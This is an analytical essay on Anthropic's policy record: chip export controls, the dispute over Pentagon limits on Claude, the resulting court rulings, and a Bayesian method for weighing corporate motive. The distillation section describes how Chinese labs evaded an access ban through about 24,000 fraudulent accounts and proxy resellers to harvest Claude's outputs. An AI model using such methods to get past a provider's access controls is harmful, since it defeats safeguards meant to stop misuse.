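The best-remembered part of the comments is Anthropic's statement that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia, whose sales the rule would limit, told CNBC that American firms should focus on innovation rather than "tall tales" about heavy, sensitive electronics being smuggled that way.

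Nvidia had attacked the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had also pointed to documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and much bigger ones have come to light since. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Anthropic was right about the scale of the problem, though its two anecdotes were unrepresentative of how most of the chips get there.

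The request failed anyway. The administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before it would have taken effect.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. In its response, Anthropic praised the plan's support for data centres, federal use of AI, and research into controlling and understanding AI systems. It wished the plan did more to make developers report publicly on their safety tests. It also objected to the administration's decision that month to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

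Supporters of H20 sales could point out that Huawei already made chips with more raw computing power. Anthropic answered that Huawei was struggling to make enough of them, as two senior Commerce officials had told Congress. It also said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which limits how fast a model can generate text. It added that selling American chips would not persuade Beijing to give up on self-reliance. Nvidia and the White House both opposed Anthropic on this question, and it lost again. By January 2026 the administration had opened the way for sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

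### Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has also chosen to restrict its own sales. It already refused to serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another country where it does not offer Claude. The ban applied wherever the company was based, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access too. Anthropic said it did this because Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and because such companies could use Claude to help China's armed forces or to improve rival models.

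Five months later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of evading the ban. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and had trained their own models on the results. The laboratories got in through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

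| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, and ways to answer politically sensitive questions without breaching censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that operate a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and the use of software tools |

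The campaigns were recognisable because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A single one of these requests, such as a prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst, might look harmless. DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which produces material for training another model to reason. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

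Outsiders cannot check these logs. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies had seen the same actors. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately complained that month to the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI share a commercial grievance, so neither is a neutral witness, but their accusations are specific and consistent with each other.

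Anthropic asked AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers for "rapid, coordinated action". It argued on safety grounds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against helping someone make a biological weapon, and on geopolitical grounds that authoritarian governments could use them for cyberattacks and surveillance. Anthropic objected to fraud and to who was doing the copying. In the post, it called distillation itself a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

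### How much distillation explains

Distillation became central to Anthropic's case for chip controls because it offered an explanation for why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the controls. In the February post, Anthropic wrote that this progress depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that people were wrong to take it as evidence that the controls had failed. It then argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that this made the controls more important.

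In July Amodei described distillation as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch, and as a way for China to "partially evade chip bans". Both can be true, since a method can need fewer chips and still need some. But the less computing power distillation requires, the less chip controls can do to stop it, and the more stopping it depends on American companies guarding their own models.

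Anthropic's figures do not show how much distillation mattered. DeepSeek, whose model set off the argument about export controls in January 2025, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. But it may have taken far more from OpenAI, and a small number of well-chosen examples can be valuable. Anthropic's *2028* also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet describing distillation as a "back door" that Chinese laboratories rely on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said they used it to avoid building their own supply of training data. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but it does not show how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

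The US government sided with Anthropic. According to The Next Web, on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

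Moonshot's next model is a partial test of Anthropic's account of distillation. Anthropic exposed Moonshot's distillation campaign in February and said it was strengthening its defences. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot may have already collected the data it needed, found another way to get access, or been able to do most of the work itself. Only the last explanation would seriously weaken Anthropic's account, and nobody outside Moonshot knows which is right. On the public evidence, distillation looks more like one important factor among several than the main one, especially as even Anthropic describes China's researchers as world-class.

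### Promoting American AI abroad

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump was in Beijing for talks with Xi Jinping. The paper proposed a three-part programme. The first part repeated Anthropic's earlier requests on smuggling and enforcement and added requests on chipmaking machines and the foreign data centres where Chinese companies use restricted chips. Anthropic pointed out that the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

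In the second part, on distillation, Anthropic suggested that Congress declare distillation attacks illegal and that the government make it easier for American laboratories to share information about them. It was unclear whether existing law already prohibited the attacks. Anthropic could ban the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but it wanted the government to punish the companies behind them. These proposals met little resistance in Washington, where the White House had already published a memo on the subject and a bill on distillation had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously.

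The third request was new. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep promoting the worldwide adoption of American chips and models, so that Chinese companies would not get "the global footholds" they need to compete on cost. Anthropic's review of the AI Action Plan ten months earlier had not mentioned the plan's export programme. This request also has less to do with safety than the other two. A wider lead might give developers time for precautions, but whether a data centre in Brazil runs American or Chinese models has little effect on how much time they get. Anthropic's reason is that countries which build on American technology will join the coalition that sets the rules.

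None of the three parts would have required anything of American developers. The list omitted the mandatory safety testing that Anthropic had raised in March 2025 as a possibility if evidence of critical risks emerged. Amodei returned to domestic safeguards in his June essay and again in July, when Anthropic disagreed with most of the industry.

### The open-weight letter

The release of Kimi K3 alarmed American companies and officials, partly because anyone could download and run the open-weight model. The Trump administration considered action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI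 development*, credited Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios described Nvidia's Huang as its leader. Early signatories also included Meta and Palantir. Quartz (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and by August the letter had 235 signatories.

The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they too can be breached or misused, or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Many also had commercial reasons to sign. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent and that Chinese models might lower AI prices for everyone.

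Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the names missing from the letter were far more interesting than those on it, according to The Next Web.

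Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would help with neither of his two main fears.

His greater fear, as in his essays, was that an authoritarian government would overtake the US in AI. That danger is the same whether or not a model's weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. His lesser fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights increase this risk because nobody can monitor their use or recall them, but a ban on legitimate American businesses using them probably wouldn't affect terrorists. He acknowledged that a ban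 would shield American AI companies from competition, and said this had never been his goal.

Amodei instead proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking machines out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. He also explained why he could not sign the letter. Its supporters claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, particularly in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

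His account of Anthropic's record is accurate. In March 2025 the company asked for export limits on certain model weights, but the Diffusion Rule, which it wanted to strengthen, did not restrict published models. His proposals could still keep some open models off the market. If a model failed a mandatory test because it could help make a weapon, and anyone could remove its safeguards, the developer could hardly publish the weights. Penalties for distillation might have a similar effect. If Washington imposed sanctions on Moonshot, many American companies would probably stop using Kimi even if that remained legal.

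The testing proposal is also hardest to enforce in China, which worries Amodei most, because a laboratory there can publish a model without asking an American agency. He accepted that testing would have to be global and would need the Communist Party's agreement, which he thought possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

### Leaving the industry council

Six weeks later Anthropic broke with the industry more formally by leaving the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. On 3 September 2026 ITI had asked congressional leaders in a letter to remove three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three bills and left over the disagreement, as Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. An ITI spokesperson confirmed the reason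 and said that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position" of ITI's members.

ITI argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quoted its warning that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology is harmful, because foreign customers would stop trusting that technology. This challenges *2028*, in which Anthropic wanted both tighter controls and more exports. If foreign buyers come to see American chips as instruments of the US government, tighter controls will hurt exports. Anthropic's best answer is that the controls mainly affect sales to China, while the exports it wants to increase would go to other countries. That answer is weaker for a tracking requirement, which would also apply to chips in friendly countries.

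Anthropic had unusual allies. Curi listed the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass among the bills' supporters, and Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren also campaigned for the bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed their inclusion in the defence bill as a major step forward (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

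### The three bills

Each bill deals with a different way China could get computing power. The table describes the bills as of early December 2026, after months of negotiation.

| Bill | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; require a licence for remote access | ITI called 18 months "an eternity" in this industry |
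| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, to catch those that end up somewhere else | Foreign buyers may lose trust in American products |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, and otherwise apply American controls to their companies' machines | The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines |

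Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, defends it by arguing that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority" (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). He also presented the bill as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. Supporters want a law because officials can relax a regulation to help trade talks, as they did with the H20.

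The bill's rule on remote access would close the gap that Anthropic identified in *2028*. The Commerce Department's November rule controls chip shipments to certain foreign data centres, whereas the bill would require a licence to use the chips remotely.

The MATCH Act would control exports of foreign chipmaking machines on the legal basis that they contain American technology. Ben Buchanan regretted that the Biden administration had not done this. Negotiators softened the bill. Under one of the changes, described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft would have banned outright. China is expected to provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, thinks the bill would still stop exports of several important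 machines that China can buy today.

Even if all three bills pass, Anthropic will get less than it asked for. Amodei wants no powerful chips sold to China. The 18-month ban covers Blackwell chips, but the older H200 would remain available case by case unless Congress objected. The H200 is considerably better than the H20, whose sale Anthropic fought in 2025.

The bills came closer to becoming law over the autumn. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, and in July the bills' supporters got all three into the Senate's defence package. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill then stalled for unrelated reasons. Senate Democrats blocked it over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by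 only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

The chip measures gained momentum in November after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies having shared sensitive information. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed approved the bills. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill containing all three measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House might vote that week.

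Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the text. The main uncertainty is Trump, who said during the summer that he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voter identification bill. But his officials gave technical help with the three chip bills, which they probably would not have done if he meant to veto them.

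Nvidia's opposition has also faded. In 2025 it persuaded Congress, with White House backing, to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. At the December hearing Banks asked Huang why he now claimed to support what Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat. The company has less to lose now because it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and those sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. On 30 November it announced that many of its cloud customers outside the US would have to install software that can track chips for government audits, which makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking would drive buyers away.

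### Lobbying money

Anthropic's own spending on federal lobbying rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024, according to TechCrunch, and to about $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is smaller than the $5 million that Banks attributed to Nvidia for a single campaign, but large for a company that had been lobbying for only a few years. Companies must list the issues they lobbied on and the parts of government they contacted, but they report a single total for each quarter, so the disclosures don't show how much Anthropic spent lobbying on chips, safety rules or government contracts.

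Money was probably not decisive for the three bills. The companies on the other side had far more of it, and the votes came from members of both parties who already wanted to restrict China.

### How the requests changed

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to China | Control the H20 | Sell no powerful chips |
| Other routes to chips | Anti-smuggling agreements, review of smaller orders, more enforcement money | The same aims, plus chip tracking and limits on the use of foreign data centres |
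| Chipmaking machines | Support for existing controls | Tighter controls on sales and servicing |
| American models | Export limits on certain weights; no sales to Chinese-owned companies | Make distillation attacks illegal and deter them |
| American AI abroad | More chips for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres | Promote American chips and models worldwide |
| Safety testing | Build government capacity, and require tests if evidence of critical risks emerges | Require tests of all sufficiently capable models |

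Anthropic has consistently opposed chip sales to China, including when the administration allowed them and when most of the industry wanted them. Since March 2025 it has also called for more spending on enforcement. Its requests grew partly because Chinese companies found new ways around the controls, such as renting chips in Malaysia or copying a model's answers through a proxy. A company that wanted to limit China's AI then had a reason to ask for rules on both.

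The export drive needs a different explanation, because no loophole in the chip controls made it necessary. It is the clearest widening of Anthropic's requests in the record, extending them from restrictions on China to what other countries should buy. Anthropic also strengthened its request for safety testing over the same period, so geopolitics did not simply replace that request, but Anthropic left it out of the paper it published while the president was in Beijing.

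## Military work and the limits developers set on it

Anthropic campaigns to keep advanced chips away from China's armed forces, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used its models since 2024. OpenAI and Google also supply these agencies. All three companies used to have rules against much of this work and have since loosened them.

### How the rules changed

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue. It deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, both senior Google executives, explained the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development".

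OpenAI had loosened its limits a year earlier, with less explanation. In January 2024 it removed the ban on military work from its usage policy but kept a ban on weapons. It said it wanted to allow national security projects that fitted its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. By December it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

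Anthropic kept its general policy but wrote exceptions for selected government customers. In June 2024 it let some agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. That November Palantir began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on classified networks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, from March 2025. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size.

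| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until January 2024: no "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Since then: no using its services to "develop or use weapons" |
| Google | 2018: no weapons or technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Since February 2025: "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
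| Anthropic, for government customers | June 2024: foreign intelligence analysis allowed, but not "the design or use of weapons" | January 2026, for the Pentagon: offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection allowed, but not "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" |

In about 18 months, Anthropic went from allowing analysts to read foreign intelligence with Claude to allowing the military to attack computer systems with it. The change is easy to underrate because the company never deleted a public pledge.

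The remaining limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

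Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That argument would no longer apply if the models improved enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law gives little protection against surveillance the law does not cover. Amodei described one such gap in his June essay. American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI will make that analysis far more revealing.

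The Pentagon cared most about who decides how the military uses AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

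Michael said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if the department phoned in real time to ask. He took this to mean that the company was claiming the power to approve operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of a later ruling, links this complaint to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

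The complaint about phone calls is partly reasonable, since commanders don't want to call a supplier during an operation. But it applied to only two uses, and the Pentagon could have used another company for those.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

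Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Donald Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As of September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

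After Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, the government did not act as if it feared sabotage. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

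| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
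| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Cancels this designation and blocks the contractor boycott and the wider federal ban | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

Lin found the government's case weak. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was a lack of trust, which Michael had based partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She left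 the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

Two of the three judges in Washington had seemed sympathetic to the government since the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if Anthropic cannot change a model once it is installed, it shapes each new one in training, and the Pentagon will need new ones. Katsas also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

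Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes, because it lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they conflict over why the government acted. Lin had the stronger evidence on this, given the president's post and Michael's complaint about the press. Katsas was right that Anthropic would have lost its contract for the refusal alone, but losing a contract is a much smaller penalty than being named a threat to national security.

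Most of those who filed briefs in Washington supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google among Anthropic's supporters, along with ITI, the trade association that Anthropic later left over chip exports. The government's one listed supporter was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is the best argument for the Pentagon's demand, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. However, it is a better reason to choose a different supplier than to apply the label.

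The dispute was still unresolved at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), but it could not stop its contractors from using Claude in their other work. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was still open in October. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

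Congress could also settle this for future suppliers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions language in a defence bill pending in July that would bar the government from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons, but it wrote the limits differently. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

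Anthropic had wanted to rule out autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause rules it out only where existing rules already do, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policy. OpenAI also runs its models on its own cloud service, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But they might catch a breach that Anthropic would miss, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

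Google's terms are known mainly from the press. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let its models be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

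All three developers stated similar concerns. The Pentagon accepted them from the two companies that let it decide what those concerns meant in practice. Anthropic's refusal to do the same is some of the best available evidence about its motives, though it needs weighing against what the company stood to gain and lose.

### Whether a democratic lead requires military work

The case for supplying the military follows from the democratic-lead argument. If AI will determine which states can coerce others, better models protect democracies only once their soldiers and intelligence officers can use them. In June 2026 Amodei asked democracies to make enough AI-powered drones, cyber defences and classified computing capacity to defend one another. A developer that believed this but refused to work with the Pentagon would leave the work to companies that might care less about safety.

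However, the argument doesn't justify everything the developers have agreed to. It is about deterring powerful authoritarian states, but a military that buys a general-purpose model can use it for whatever the government orders. The raid on Venezuela, for example, had little to do with staying ahead of China. If the military did use Claude there, neither of Anthropic's two limits prohibited that use.

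The stronger objection is that such work normalises what people worried about AI once wanted to prevent. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Hassabis signed it, and in 2018 he and DeepMind's other founders pledged never to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 he signed the post announcing that Google had dropped its own promise. Anthropic's position in the Pentagon dispute was also far from the ban the 2015 letter sought. It objected to autonomous warfare with today's models, and Amodei's public refusal included an offer to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable.

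Competition leads developers to relax their limits sooner, because each company that does so makes it harder for the next to keep its own. Hegseth could treat Anthropic's two limits as unreasonable because, as he told its executives, other suppliers had "never raised" such concerns.

Anthropic can rightly answer that without a Pentagon contract it would have had no demands to refuse, and the public would know much less about what the military wanted. But its refusal has not so far bound anyone else. The models replacing Claude come with looser terms, so the practical gain depends on Congress or the courts. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to put such limits into the annual defence bill.

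### Autonomous weapons at home and abroad

In his June essay, Amodei went further than Anthropic's contract by proposing a legal ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. He was less restrictive than the contract about using them against foreign adversaries, for which he saw "a legitimate case", and gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example.

He also wanted accountability rules requiring all such weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers instead of blindly following commands. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to look for and obey legitimate authority. Nobody has shown that such training would remain reliable in combat, and an enemy would have a strong reason to attack the switch.

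Yao Xu and Guo Borui criticised the distinction in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argued that the dangers of autonomous weapons cross national borders, so a framework concerned with humanity's long-term safety would apply the ban everywhere. In their view, Amodei had turned AI safety into a matter of American domestic security, partly to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration.

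The accusation about motive is weak. Amodei had already written in his public refusal on 26 February, before the designation, that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, so he did not adopt the view to win back favour. His essay also proposed restricting the administration by banning these weapons in law enforcement and stopping agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, which was unlikely to please officials who had just blacklisted his company for limiting surveillance.

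Their point about borders is harder to answer. The best defence of Amodei is that the domestic ban deals with a separate danger. Soldiers and police may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and an army of drones would remove that check. This danger comes from a government's own weapons, so a national law is the natural way to deal with it. If a democracy also gave up the weapons for use abroad while Russia or China kept theirs, it might lose a war, and its citizens could end up under the kind of government the ban was meant to prevent. A worldwide ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

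This defence explains why a country might start with a ban at home, but a system that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is just as deadly abroad. The accountability rules would mostly protect Americans, since a villager in a war zone cannot ask an American court to stop a drone. Any government could also adopt the same distinction. If China banned autonomous weapons at home and built them for use against foreigners, it would be following Amodei's rule, and the arms race that researchers predicted in 2015 would go ahead.

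The distinction between domestic and foreign use may also fail in a crisis. A government that had drones built to fight a foreign army could turn them on its own people, and a statute would be unlikely to deter a ruler willing to do that. The domestic ban therefore depends on the accountability rules working, above all on machines that would refuse an unlawful order. Designing them is the kind of technical safety problem Anthropic was founded to study, and in February it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons at all.

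## How to tell principle from commercial interest

Anthropic would benefit if Chinese developers fell behind, and it asks governments for rules that would set them back. A company that sincerely feared an authoritarian lead in AI would ask for the same rules, so the fact that Anthropic would benefit is by itself almost no evidence of a commercial motive.

### Weighing an act as evidence

An act is evidence about a firm's motive only if it is more likely under one motive than another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the act if the firm is acting on principle by its probability if the firm is following its commercial interest. Multiplying the prior odds that the firm is acting on principle rather than commercial interest by this ratio gives the odds after the act.

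| Act | Probability under principle | Probability under interest | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm supports a rule that hurts its competitors | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A firm keeps a position that costs it a large contract | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 for principle |
| A firm drops a position when money is at stake | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 3 to 1 for interest |

*Illustrative numbers only.*

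The first act is equally likely under both motives, so it doesn't change the odds. The second is three times as likely if the motive is principle, so it moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of principle, a 75% chance. But a sceptic who began at 9 to 1 against principle would still be at 3 to 1 against after seeing the second act.

If two acts are each three times as likely from a principled company as from a commercially motivated one, together they turn even odds into 9 to 1 in favour of principle, but only if the second is independent evidence. A company that has noticed that defying Washington attracts good engineers might defy it twice for that reason, and we would learn very little more about its motives from the second time.

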